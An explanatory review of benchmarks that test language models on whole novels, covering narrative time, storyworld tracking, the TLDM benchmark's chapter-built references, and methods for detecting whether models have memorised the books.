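# Testing language models on whole novels: summaries, storyworlds and narrative time

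## What following a novel asks of a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can use this ability to answer questions, write summaries or hold a conversation. Some researchers test these programs by giving them a complete novel and a question about it, such as what happened, where a character ended up or how many years went by. They then compare the program's answer with one they have reason to trust. *NovelQA* (2024), one such test, gives the usual reason for using fiction, which is that novels are long and complex and their plots are coherent from start to end.

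### Tokens, windows and the length of a book

Models read text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 3,000-word chapter is roughly 4,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the model cannot use any text that does not fit in it.

The 177 books in a widely used test collection average 70,619 words, and the longest has 343,910, according to *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024). That is about 94,000 and 460,000 tokens. A context window of 8,000 tokens would hold two chapters of the average book. A window of 128,000 would hold all of the average book but not the longest one, and a window of 1 million would hold the longest one twice. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) also compares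 the lengths of ten popular novels with the maximum window sizes common among language models.

A model with a large context window can accept a long text but may not be able to use all of it. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues built the TLDM benchmark to test models on plot, characters' whereabouts and elapsed time. None of the seven models they tested, which date from early 2025, gave stable answers beyond 64,000 tokens. Tavakoli et al. (2026), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, found the same difficulty in conversations, where even models with million-token windows struggled as dialogues grew longer.

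### Why finding a planted sentence is not enough

The best-known test of a long context window is the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the hidden sentence answers. The tester then moves the needle and lengthens the haystack to find where the model starts to miss it. The test is easy to run, has one right answer, and works at any length. Models soon scored close to full marks on it.

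Part of the reason is that the question and the needle usually share words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed these shared words. One of their needles reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model can answer only if it connects the opera house with the city. They wrote 58 such pairs, placed each needle at 26 depths in five different haystacks, and tested twelve models from the 2024 generation, all advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the twelve scored less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, among the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Newer models may well do better, but the experiment showed that a model can score high on the ordinary test by matching words.

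Even this harder version only requires a model to find one fact. The haystacks consist of short snippets picked at random from ten books and joined end to end, so they contain no story to follow, and nothing later in the text makes a needle false. In novels, facts change constantly. If a letter lies in a drawer in chapter two and burns in chapter nine, a model that answers from the sentence about the drawer will be wrong about where the letter is now, even though it retrieved that sentence correctly. Evidence from real books also suggests that following a novel is harder than finding single facts. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), models did much better on claims that one sentence could settle than on claims about the book as a whole.

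Needle tests are useful for ruling models out, but passing one does not show that a model can follow a novel. Following a story requires being able to find things in it, so a model that cannot find a plain sentence in 100,000 tokens is unlikely to follow a novel of that length.

### Plot, storyworld and narrative time

A very short invented novel can serve as an example. In chapter one, set in Leeds in June 1890, Clara burns a letter in her kitchen while her son Tom begs her not to. The quarrel lasts a quarter of an hour and fills twelve pages, and another half page describes the kitchen. Chapter two goes back twenty years to Lisbon, where a sailor hands Clara the letter and tells her who wrote it. Chapter three covers Tom's next five years, on fishing boats out of Halifax, in one page.

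A reader of this book keeps track of at least three things. The first is the plot, meaning what happens and what causes it. The second is the storyworld, meaning the characters, places and objects and the state they are in at a given point. At the end, for example, Clara is in Leeds, Tom is in Halifax and the letter no longer exists. The third is narrative time, the time that passes for the characters, which here is twenty-five years from the sailor's visit to the end of the book. A reader can get one of these right and another wrong. Someone might retell the quarrel and its causes without error but have no idea whether Tom was at sea for five years or fifteen.

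There is recent evidence that models have the basic skill needed to follow a storyworld. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compared how well people and models keep track of the entities in a narrative as it unfolds. Both became less accurate as the situation grew more complicated, but the larger models were more accurate than the people. Finding out whether models can keep this up over 100,000 words requires a test of that length.

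Literary theory has terms for what makes a novel hard to follow. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) credits the Russian formalists with first separating story (what happened) from discourse (how someone tells it). The French theorist Gérard Genette added narration, which concerns who speaks. In a passage that Garcia Landa quotes, Genette also lists three relations between the time of the story and the time of the telling: order, duration and frequency.

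Order is the simplest. The invented novel tells its events in the sequence 2, 1, 3. At the end of chapter two, the most recent sentence about Clara puts her in Lisbon, but that scene takes place twenty years before the latest point in the story, when she is in a kitchen in Leeds. A model that reports the last place mentioned as her current location will be wrong.

Duration concerns speed. Genette distinguished four basic movements, which *Narrative Time* sets out as formulas. In the table, S is the time that passes in the story and T is the space the telling takes up, treated as if it were time.

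| Movement | Formula | In the invented novel |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | T = S | The quarrel over the letter |
| Summary | T < S | Tom's five years at sea in one page |
| Pause | S = 0 while T continues | The description of the kitchen |
| Ellipsis | T = 0 while S continues | The years between Lisbon and Leeds, which no chapter tells |

Page count is therefore a poor measure of how much time passes in the story. One page of the quarrel covers a little over a minute, while the one page about Tom covers five years. The longest gap in the book takes up no pages, and a reader has to work it out from the dates. Frequency adds a smaller difficulty. If Tom described the burning of the letter again in chapter three, the book would be longer but the story would not, and anyone adding up the time chapter by chapter would have to avoid counting that quarter of an hour twice.

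### Benchmarks, reference answers and random baselines

Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper use "benchmark" to mean an annotated dataset or a testing technique that others can use to measure how accurately a language model does a task. Most benchmarks need reference answers, which researchers use to score the model's answers. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early collection of questions about stories. A typical reference answer in it is "her son", for a question about how Oscar is related to Dana in the film *Ghostbusters II*.

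A reference answer is rarely the only good one. Kočiský and colleagues collected two answers to each question from people who had the plot summary in front of them, then scored one answer against the other with a measure of shared wording. The score was about 57 out of 100, so a model that scored 57 would do as well as these people on this measure, even though the number looks low.

Scores need a floor as well. A random baseline is what mismatched or guessed answers earn under the same scoring rule. In one version of the NarrativeQA task, the model ranks the roughly 30 answers that belong to a story and earns 1 if the right one comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Ranking at random earns, on average,

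(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) / 30 ≈ 0.133.

Kočiský and colleagues also tested a model given only the question. It scored 0.202 on the ranking task, presumably because a question beginning with "who" already narrows the possible answers. Their best result for a model given passages from the full story was 0.179, which is well above chance but below the score of the model given only the question. A random baseline can therefore rule out guessing, but showing whether access to the book helped requires a control without it.

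### From plot summaries to whole novels

NarrativeQA contains 1,567 stories, half of them books and half film scripts, with 46,765 questions. The question writers saw only plot summaries from Wikipedia, partly to save labour and partly so that no question would echo a single sentence of the book. Neural models of the time could not process a full story, so the researchers gave them a few retrieved passages instead, with the poor results just described. *BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) took up summarisation on the same scale, pairing out-of-copyright plays, stories and novels with human summaries of paragraphs (146,532 pairs), chapters (12,630) and whole books (405). The researchers found that news articles put most of what matters in the first quarter, whereas the words that reach a book's summary come about equally from every part. A model therefore has to use the entire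 text, which few could do at the time. *Long Document Summarization with Top-down and Bottom-up Inference* (2022) notes that a book was too long for current models, and *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, kept NarrativeQA's questions but supplied only the plot summaries.

*Are NLP Models Good at Tracing Thoughts* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reported that most datasets for narrative understanding still held stories of a few sentences, because annotating books is so expensive. By early 2024, models' context windows had grown longer than the texts in existing long-text benchmarks, and researchers returned to whole novels. *∞Bench* (2024) tested models on summarizing and answering questions about entire novels, with the main characters renamed in case the models had been trained on the books. NovelQA followed a month later, with texts of more than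 200,000 tokens, and TLDM followed in 2025. The older datasets have stayed useful longer than the scores reported on them. *Storyline Trees* (2026) evaluates its method on NovelQA, DetectiveQA (a set of detective stories) and LiteraryQA (a cleaned-up selection from NarrativeQA).

### What the existing tests cover

NarraBench, by Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, surveys twelve years of publications and identifies 78 benchmarks relevant to narrative. Half of them had no available data. Some relied on books still in copyright, and some papers linked to dead web pages.

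They judged the other 39 against a list of fifty aspects of narrative drawn from literary theory. Each aspect comes with a question, such as "How much time has passed?", and three specifications: how much of the text the question concerns, what form the answer takes, and how far readers should be expected to agree on it. Ten benchmarks met all three specifications, fourteen missed one, ten missed two, and five missed all three and were set aside. (According to the paper's introduction, 32 of the 39 fail to align exactly, which would leave seven rather than ten. The authors went on to run seven.) They estimate that the usable benchmarks cover about 27% of the fifty aspects.

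The coverage is uneven. Nineteen benchmarks deal with story, meaning characters, their relationships and plot. Five deal with discourse, two with narration, and five with what the paper calls situatedness, the real-world setting of the telling, such as author, date and genre. The paper found nothing usable on events or style. All but two of the benchmarks also assume a single correct answer, which suits a question about a character's name better than one about a character's motives.

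The 27% is a rough figure. It gives all fifty aspects equal weight, and according to the paper, nobody has yet established which matter most for understanding. It may also understate what researchers have tried, because the 34 benchmarks that remained include neither NovelQA nor the one from *One Thousand and One Pairs*, though the paper cites both.

The list's gaps in place and time matter more for judging whether a model has followed a novel. Four benchmarks on the list test the order of events, but none tests duration. The only entry for location is a dataset for identifying where a photograph was taken.

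## Choosing the novels and checking what the model already knows

The main danger in choosing novels for these tests is that the model may have learned about them in training. A model that learned the plot of *Dracula* this way can report where the characters end up without using the text provided. Researchers call this memorisation, a term that here covers everything a model learned about a book in training, whether it can recite whole pages or has only picked up the ending from a study guide.

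Language models have been trained on many novels. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So 2026) reports that the first GPT model and BERT, an early Google model, were both trained on BookCorpus, a collection of seven thousand novels. It also cites Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that Meta trained its LLaMA model on about 170,000 books, roughly a third of them fiction.

### Age, fame, length and other choices

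Books that are out of copyright are free and plentiful, and a tester can publish them along with the questions so that other people can repeat the test. *NarrativeXL* (Moskvichev and Mai, 2023) has nearly a million questions on 1,500 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. But model developers can download the same files and train on them. A book published last month is less likely to be in a model's training data, but copyright usually prevents the tester from sharing the text, and this advantage lasts only until developers train their next model.

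A novel's fame, as well as its age, affects how much a model already knows about it. A forgotten Victorian novel may exist online in one or two copies that nobody discusses, while last year's bestseller has hundreds of reviews that give away the plot. Famous books are tempting to use because other people have already summarised them. *∞Bench* took its novels from websites and lists the study-guide publishers SparkNotes and CliffsNotes as sources. Books with study guides are among those a model is most likely to know.

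The right length for the novels depends on the models being tested. In *∞Bench*, the input averages about 190,000 tokens for an English question about a novel and about 2 million for a Chinese one, which is more than many models can take in at once. A tester who wants to find the length at which a model starts to fail also needs short books.

Chapter divisions let the tester ask about the first half of a book or build a reference answer one chapter at a time, but requiring them excludes novels without clear chapters. The tester should also check that each file holds a whole novel, because nineteenth-century publishers often issued novels in several volumes, and digital libraries may list each volume as a separate book.

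### How TLDM chose its forty texts

Hamilton and colleagues chose old books for TLDM. They matched Project Gutenberg's catalogue against one that Hamilton and Piper (2023) compiled in *MultiHATHI*, which covers about 10.2 million works in the HathiTrust Digital Library and records which are fiction. A classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) predicted some of the fiction labels. The match produced 6,219 English works of fiction in the public domain, averaging 241 pages.

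Hamilton and colleagues drew books at random from these and kept those that had clear chapters and appeared to follow a single narrative. They took the first ten suitable texts in each of four length groups. They measured length by removing material outside the story and counting tokens with the tokenizer from Google's Gemma 2 model. The forty texts average 27 chapters, and the average chapter has 2,845 words, or 3,696 tokens.

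Random selection helps here because most of the books are obscure. The list includes some less famous works by well-known authors, such as Anthony Trollope, Willa Cather and Arthur Conan Doyle. Much of the rest is popular fiction that few people now read.

The titles on the list also show that at least five of the forty texts are parts of longer works, not whole novels.

| Length in tokens | Approximate length in words | Parts of longer works, out of ten texts |
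|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 | Under 24,000 | *The Battle of the Strong*, volume 2; *The Caxtons*, part 12; *Godolphin*, volume 5 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 24,000 to 48,000 | *What Will He Do With It*, book 10 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 48,000 to 96,000 | *The Earl's Promise*, volume 2 |
| Over 128,000 | Over 96,000 | None |

At least one other entry seems to combine two separate works. It is called *Alexander's Bridge and The Barrel Organ* and credits two authors, Willa Cather and Alfred Noyes. Adding up the time that passes in two unrelated works does not give a meaningful total. *Discourses of Keidansky* may also be a collection, judging by its title.

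The benchmark is still valid with these entries, because TLDM compares a model's answer about a whole text with the same model's answers about its chapters, which works even for volume 2 of a novel. But the entries complicate comparisons between the length groups. Three of the ten shortest texts start partway through a story, and several others are children's books or Christmas tales, whereas the longest group consists mostly of full-length novels for adults. Some of any difference in scores between the groups may therefore come from the kind of book. With only ten texts in a group, a few unusual ones can noticeably shift its average. Someone building a similar collection could avoid most of these problems by reading the title page and the first and last chapters of every file.

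### The name cloze test

The developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so a tester who wants to find out whether a model knows a particular book has to question the model. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used method called name cloze, in which the model fills in a character's name that is missing from a passage.

The method has four steps:

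1. A program searches the book for passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain exactly one person's name and no other names of any kind.
2. The tester picks 100 of these passages at random and blanks out the name in each.
3. The model receives one passage at a time, with an instruction to supply the missing name and to guess if unsure. The instruction includes two solved examples, one of which is the line "Stay gold, Ponyboy, stay gold" with the name removed.
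4. The book's score is the share of the 100 names that the model gets right.

The passages are chosen so that understanding them is almost no help in answering. In one, a narrator curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. Nothing in the passage reveals that the person she curses is called Kate, so a model that answers "Kate" has probably seen *Fifty Shades of Grey*, or at least that part of it.

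Two baselines support this reasoning. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, scored 0.6%. Chang and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Scores varied widely from book to book.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
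| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 26% | 5% |
| *Beloved* | 9% | 4% |

GPT-4 averaged 24.4% on a set of novels published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy. It scored below 6% on every other category, including 3.3% on bestsellers and 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. The pre-1923 set contains many classics, so its high average does not mean that GPT-4 knew old novels in general.

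Chang and colleagues also estimated how often each book appears on the web by searching Google for the exact wording of ten short word sequences from it and counting the results. They compared these counts with GPT-4's scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the books in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the scores and the counts, since people copy, quote and discuss popular books more. The web sources for copyrighted books included reviews and study sites as well as complete copies. A tester can get a rough idea of the risk that a model already knows a book by searching for a few of its sentences.

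### Does knowing the book help with other tasks?

A model's ability to fill in names matters mainly if it affects other tasks. Chang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether it does, using a 250-word passage from each book.

In one task, the models had to predict the year a book was first published. GPT-4's average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it had memorised best, as measured by the name cloze test, and 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorised least. ChatGPT's errors were 3.3 and 29.8 years. Memorisation probably helped a lot, because a model that can identify *Pride and Prejudice* can recall its publication date.

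The other experiment is closer to what TLDM tests. GPT-4 and the researchers each estimated how much time passes in each passage, and the researchers did so without knowing which book it came from. The rank correlation between GPT-4's estimates and theirs was 0.50 for the best-known tenth of the books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth. This difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when they compared the best-known fifth with the least-known fifth (0.47 against 0.46). If memorisation helps with this task, it seems to help only with the very best-known books.

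This makes sense, since no reference work lists how many minutes pass in a given paragraph of *Emma*. But the result may not carry over to whole novels, because plot summaries often give a story's time span, such as one summer or twenty years, and a model could have memorized it.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT tested in 2023 are now outdated. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the name cloze test on somewhat newer models with passages from 20 popular books. GPT-4o filled in 38.6% of the names in English. Meta's smallest Llama 3.1 model got 8.5% and its largest 33.1%. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, as one would expect if the models had not seen them.

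They also gave the models passages with nothing removed and asked for the title and author. GPT-4o got 92.3% of these right, more than twice its name cloze score. A low name cloze score is therefore weak evidence that a model does not know a book. The model may be unable to fill in a missing name but still recognise the novel and remember how it ends.

Translating the book does not reliably stop a model from recognizing it either. Srivastava and colleagues machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translation of these books. GPT-4o still named the title and author 69.4% of the time.

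Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of a book's exact wording a model has stored. Their method needs the probability that the model gives to each possible next token, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took a stretch of 100 tokens from the book, gave the model the first 50 and calculated how likely it was to produce the other 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

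p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, p would be only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a stretch as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, then worked out what share of the text fell inside at least one memorised stretch.

They did this for 200 books and 14 models. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but there were exceptions. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book. Given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated nearly the whole novel. The same model had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4% and 6% for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A tester therefore cannot assume that a book's result on one model holds for another.

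As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the calculation on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting training data for Llama 3.1. The only passages that counted as memorised were copyright notices and popular quotations. This is good evidence that the method does not count fluent guesses as memorised text.

They also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5% of *Beloved* when measured with prompts of 50 tokens from the book, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. A test on a whole novel supplies far more text than that, so a check that uses short passages may miss a good deal of memorisation.

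Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, but these do not remove what a model has learned. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four such systems.

### New books and changed names

The most direct remedy is to use books that the model cannot have seen. For example, *One Thousand and One Pairs* used 67 recently published novels. Unpublished stories are safer, but a tester needs writers willing to supply them. In both cases the protection weakens over time. A novel from 2024 was new to the models of early 2025 but may well be in the training data of models released in late 2026. The tester should record each book's publication date and compare it with the date each model's training data ends.

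Changing the names is easier and works on books of any age. The *∞Bench* annotators replaced the names of the main characters and other prominent names, and made the same changes in the questions and answers. The aim is to keep a model from connecting facts it has learned about Elizabeth Bennet with the renamed character.

Several experiments suggest that names help models a lot. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) replaced the characters' names in passages from television shows, films and novels. Sheldon and Amy, for example, were given codes (P0 and P1), other English names (Andrew and Sally) or Chinese names (Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang). The Chinese names were the most effective at stopping the models from recognising a passage's source. Replacing the names with culturally distant ones lowered accuracy on a set of story-understanding tasks by up to 45.2%.

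One objection to changing names is that they also carry information. Roland and So cite the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, who points out that a character's name can indicate region, gender and class. A model that does worse after the change may therefore have lost a legitimate clue. Jiang and Ferraro checked for this by giving the altered passages to people, whose accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The new names are therefore unlikely to have spoiled the questions, though models may still find the mismatch between names and setting more confusing than people do.

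The effect persists in newer models. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, tested models on scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*, in which courtiers insult each other politely. When they changed all the characters' names but kept the dialogue and relationships the same, the accuracy of Qwen3.8-Max, a large model from Alibaba, fell from 67.91% to 58.17%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on experts' explanations of the drama did not lose accuracy (63.39% before and 64.07% after). These tests used single scenes, so the size of the drop may be different for a whole novel.

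Models can still recognise a famous book after its characters are renamed. When Srivastava and colleagues blanked out the character's name in English passages of only about 65 tokens each, the share of titles and authors that models identified fell from 63.8% to 33.6% on average. With a complete novel, the model also has the whole plot as a clue. Renaming is also harder to do well over 100,000 words, because the tester has to catch every nickname, surname and form of address. It works best as an extra precaution with books that are already obscure.

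### Giving the model only the title and author

A tester can also measure how much the text contributes by leaving it out. In TLDM, Hamilton and colleagues gave each model only a book's title and author, then set the usual tasks as if it had read the text. They compared the results with those for the full text, averaging both over the seven models from early 2025.

| Task | Effect of removing the text |
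|---|---|
| Summarise the plot, one sentence per chapter | Score fell by about a third |
| Give each character's last known location | Score fell to near zero |
| Estimate how much time passes | No change |

Hamilton and colleagues see limited evidence of memorisation in these results. The storyworld result supports this view most clearly, because a model that knew these books well should have been able to place at least some of the characters. However, scores on this task were low even with the full text.

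The summary result is harder to interpret. The model kept two thirds of its score without seeing the book, which could reflect memorisation, but also guessing, since some titles reveal much of the plot. One of the forty texts is *Tom Swift and His Undersea Search*, with a subtitle about treasure at the bottom of the Atlantic, and those details are enough to write a passable summary. The scoring rule measures similarity of meaning, so a vague but plausible summary can earn part of the score.

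Having the book made no difference to the models' scores on the time task. They may have made default guesses. A model that answers "one year" for every Victorian novel will be fairly close for many of them, and the scoring rule rewards close answers. If so, the time scores for the full text need not reflect reading either, since the same guess would have earned them. The models could also have remembered how long each story lasts, but this seems unlikely for obscure books whose characters they could not place.

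To separate memory from guessing, the tester could also score each title-only answer against the reference answer for a different book of similar length. If the answers score about as well against the wrong book as against the right one, the model is guessing. If they score clearly better against the right book, either the model remembers something or the title contains a clue. Reading the answers would also help, because a model that gives the same two or three durations for most of the forty titles is unlikely to be remembering the books.

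In the title-only control, a low score is poor evidence that the model does not know a novel if the test text is a later volume of it. The example prompt for *The Battle of the Strong* gives the novel's title and tells the model to cover chapters 1 to 12, but does not say that the text is volume 2. A model that remembered the novel perfectly might describe the opening chapters of volume 1 and score badly.

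TLDM also includes the title and author in the prompt when it supplies the full text, so the model always has a cue to recall training data about the novel. A tester could add a version with the text but no title or author, and another that also changes the names. Lower scores on these versions than on the original would suggest that the model had been relying on memorized material.

Testers can apply the same kind of control to single multiple-choice questions. Kang and colleagues gave a model the answer options without the scene and rewrote any question the model could still answer. This catches badly written options as well as memorised answers, and a tester can do it before paying to run whole novels through a model.

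## Making reference answers when nobody has annotated the whole book

The forty TLDM texts contain about three million words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take about 200 hours, before writing down anything about plot, whereabouts or elapsed time. Having a second reader check the first would double that. Splitting a book among several people saves less time than one might hope, because whoever takes chapter twenty has to know who the characters are and what their situation is at the end of chapter nineteen.

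Having read the book is often not enough either. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* that annotators who work from memory can check only surface-level points. For example, few people who finished a long novel last week could name the room where a minor character last appeared.

*LongNovel* (2026), which tests whether models can spot errors in summaries of novels, used sixteen annotators to cover 29 Chinese books in units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. For each unit, one person drafted a summary and two others revised it. This labour produced only summaries, with no separate record of locations or dates.

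### Readers, experts, existing summaries and models

Testers have four main ways to avoid annotating the whole book. They can ask readers to write their own questions, hire experts for a small sample, use existing summaries, or have a model read the book in short pieces.

People who had read the novels wrote the claims in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, and *NovelQA* also relies on manual annotation. A reader who thinks of a question usually knows the answer already, so writing questions takes much less work than recording everything in the book. But the questions cover only what the reader chose to ask about, so they don't give a full record of where every character is.

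Experts can do more exacting work on a few books. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had two experts match each sentence of a plot summary to the chapters it describes, for four novels including *Kim* and *Carmilla*. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

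A kappa of 0.74 means that the experts' agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. They discussed their disagreements and settled on 172 matches. A language model then did the same task for all 150 novels.

The summaries in that study came from Wikipedia, and matching their sentences to chapters showed how much they leave out. The summaries average 990 tokens, and the novels average 147,173. On average, 22% of a novel's chapters matched no sentence in its summary, and 9% of the sentences matched no chapter, often because they gave background that the novel does not state, such as the year of the setting. A Wikipedia summary can therefore serve as a reference for the main plot, but not for where a minor character ends up. Suitable summaries are also scarce. Hicke and colleagues searched Wikipedia for plot summaries of English works on Project Gutenberg, excluding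 one-word titles, and found only 80 suitable books. They added 70 more by other means. Books with Wikipedia summaries also carry a higher risk of memorisation.

Having a model read the book in pieces removes most of the human labour. Deng and colleagues split 16 novels, mostly published in 2025, into passages of 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the facts in each one, from its central theme to small details. GPT-4o then removed facts that were unsupported, speculative or trivial, which left 22,333. Three graduate students checked a random sample of 1,185 facts and agreed with 99.3% of GPT-4o's judgments that a fact was supported by its passage. The researchers used this set of facts to score all eight models they tested.

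TLDM takes the idea further. Each model makes its own reference answers, and nobody checks them.

### How TLDM builds a reference from chapters

Hamilton and colleagues give a model one chapter at a time and have it do the three TLDM tasks. They combine the chapter answers into a single reference answer for the whole text. Then they have the same model do the tasks again with the complete text and score the new answer against the reference.

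All three prompts begin with the title and author, a statement that the model has received a narrative, and a request for a brief response, followed by the task.

| Task | Instruction | Joining rule for chapter answers | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Write one sentence per chapter saying what happens, without referring to the narrative itself | Put the sentences one after another | Similarity of meaning |
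| Storyworld | List each character with their last physical location; leave out groups | Keep the last location recorded for each character | Jaccard similarity (items in both lists divided by items in either) plus similarity of meaning |
| Narrative time | Give an exact number and a unit: minutes, hours or days | Convert to seconds and add up | Absolute relative error |

All scores run from 0 to 1. The whole-text prompts end with an extra line that limits the answer to a range of chapters, such as 1 to 12. This range is called the window of interest, and it covers the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the novel. One set of chapter answers can serve all four windows, since the reference for the first quarter of a book needs only the answers for those chapters.

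Two details of the prompts matter for the results. The storyworld prompt includes a list of possible characters, and in the chapter-by-chapter runs this list carries forward the names from earlier chapters, which helps stop Tom in one chapter from becoming Thomas in the next. The model is therefore told who the earlier characters were, but not what happened to them. The printed prompt for estimating time offers only minutes, hours or days, although the paper describes the task as estimating hours, days, months or years. An estimate of twenty years therefore has to be given as about 7,300 days.

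Hamilton and colleagues chose chapters because developers often train a model first on stretches of 4,096 tokens and extend it to longer texts afterwards. TLDM chapters average 3,696 tokens, about the length of the text used for most of a model's training. Many chapters will be longer than that, but a chapter, unlike a fixed cut of 4,000 tokens, rarely stops in the middle of a scene. The computing for all seven models cost only $600.

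The paper prints one full example, GPT-4.1's summaries of *Christmas at Thompson Hall*, a five-chapter story by Anthony Trollope. Mrs. Brown goes looking for mustard in a Paris hotel at night to treat her husband's sore throat, and puts the mustard plaster on a stranger by mistake. The chapter-built summary describes this accident in its second, third, fourth and fifth sentences, because the later chapters keep referring back to it and the model had to explain each chapter separately. The summary written from the whole text describes it once. It also names the stranger as Mr. Jones in its second sentence, while the chapter-built version names him only in its last. Both summaries are reasonable, but they differ enough that a perfect score of 1 would be unlikely.

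The random baseline in TLDM comes from 1,440 mismatched pairs of answers and references. Hicke and colleagues used the same kind of control with BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 100. They compared every pair of human summaries of different novels and got an average of 1.23. Summaries that models wrote when given the novel's text averaged 4.19 against the human summary of the same book. Without the baseline, 4.19 would look negligible. By contrast, a middling summary score in TLDM can look better than it is, because a measure of similar meaning probably produces fairly high scores even for mismatched summaries.

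A score above the random baseline shows that the model's two answers are about the same book. Both could still be wrong.

### Consistency and correctness

The TLDM score measures consistency, which isn't always the same as correctness. In the invented novel about Clara and the letter, chapter two flashes back from Leeds to Lisbon. Even if a model answered correctly for each chapter, the joining rule would wrongly place Clara in Lisbon, because that is her last recorded location.

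Suppose two models both produce this reference and then read the whole book.

| | Clara | Tom | The sailor | Agrees with reference | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter-built reference | Lisbon | Halifax | Lisbon | | 2 of 3 |
| Model A, whole book | Lisbon | Halifax | Lisbon | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Model B, whole book | Leeds | Halifax | Lisbon | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Model A does not notice the flashback, repeats the error in the reference and gets full marks. Model B works out that Lisbon came first and loses a third of its score. (TLDM's actual scoring rule is more complicated than counting matches, but it would rank the two models the same way.)

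The joining rule caused the problem here, but a model's misreading can have the same effect. Suppose chapter one does not say who wrote the letter. A model reading only that chapter guesses that it came from a former lover, and the guess goes into the reference. In chapter two the sailor says that Clara's brother wrote it. If the model then reads the whole book and correctly writes that Clara burned her brother's letter, its summary will score lower than one that repeats the guess.

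A little arithmetic shows how far the score can be trusted. Let W be the whole-book answer, C the chapter-built reference and T the truth, and let d be the number of characters that two answers place differently. Then

|d(W, C) − d(C, T)| ≤ d(W, T) ≤ d(W, C) + d(C, T)

TLDM measures d(W, C), the number of characters on which the model and the reference disagree. A tester who wants to know whether the model is right needs d(W, T), the number of characters the model misplaces. If the reference has no errors, d(C, T) is 0 and d(W, C) equals d(W, T). If the reference has one error, as in the table, Model A's perfect agreement means it has exactly one character wrong, while Model B, with one disagreement, could have anywhere from none to two wrong. How well the agreement score measures correctness depends on the accuracy of the reference, which TLDM does not measure.

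There is some reason to expect models to read single chapters well. The graduate students who checked GPT-4o's facts about 4,000-token passages rarely found an unsupported one that had passed the filter. Hicke and colleagues tested eleven models on matching summary sentences to chapters, showing them one chapter at a time to avoid the failures that come with long texts. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of 88 out of 100 against the experts' matches. F1 falls when a model misses matches or invents them. The model they went on to use, GPT-OSS (120b), scored 80.

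But an answer that is faithful to one chapter can still be false about the book. "Clara is in Lisbon" would pass any check against chapter two, even if later chapters contradict it. *Lost in Decomposition* (2026) reports a related problem, finding that methods that split up long documents to help models handle them did worse when the parts depended strongly on one another, as the chapters of a novel usually do.

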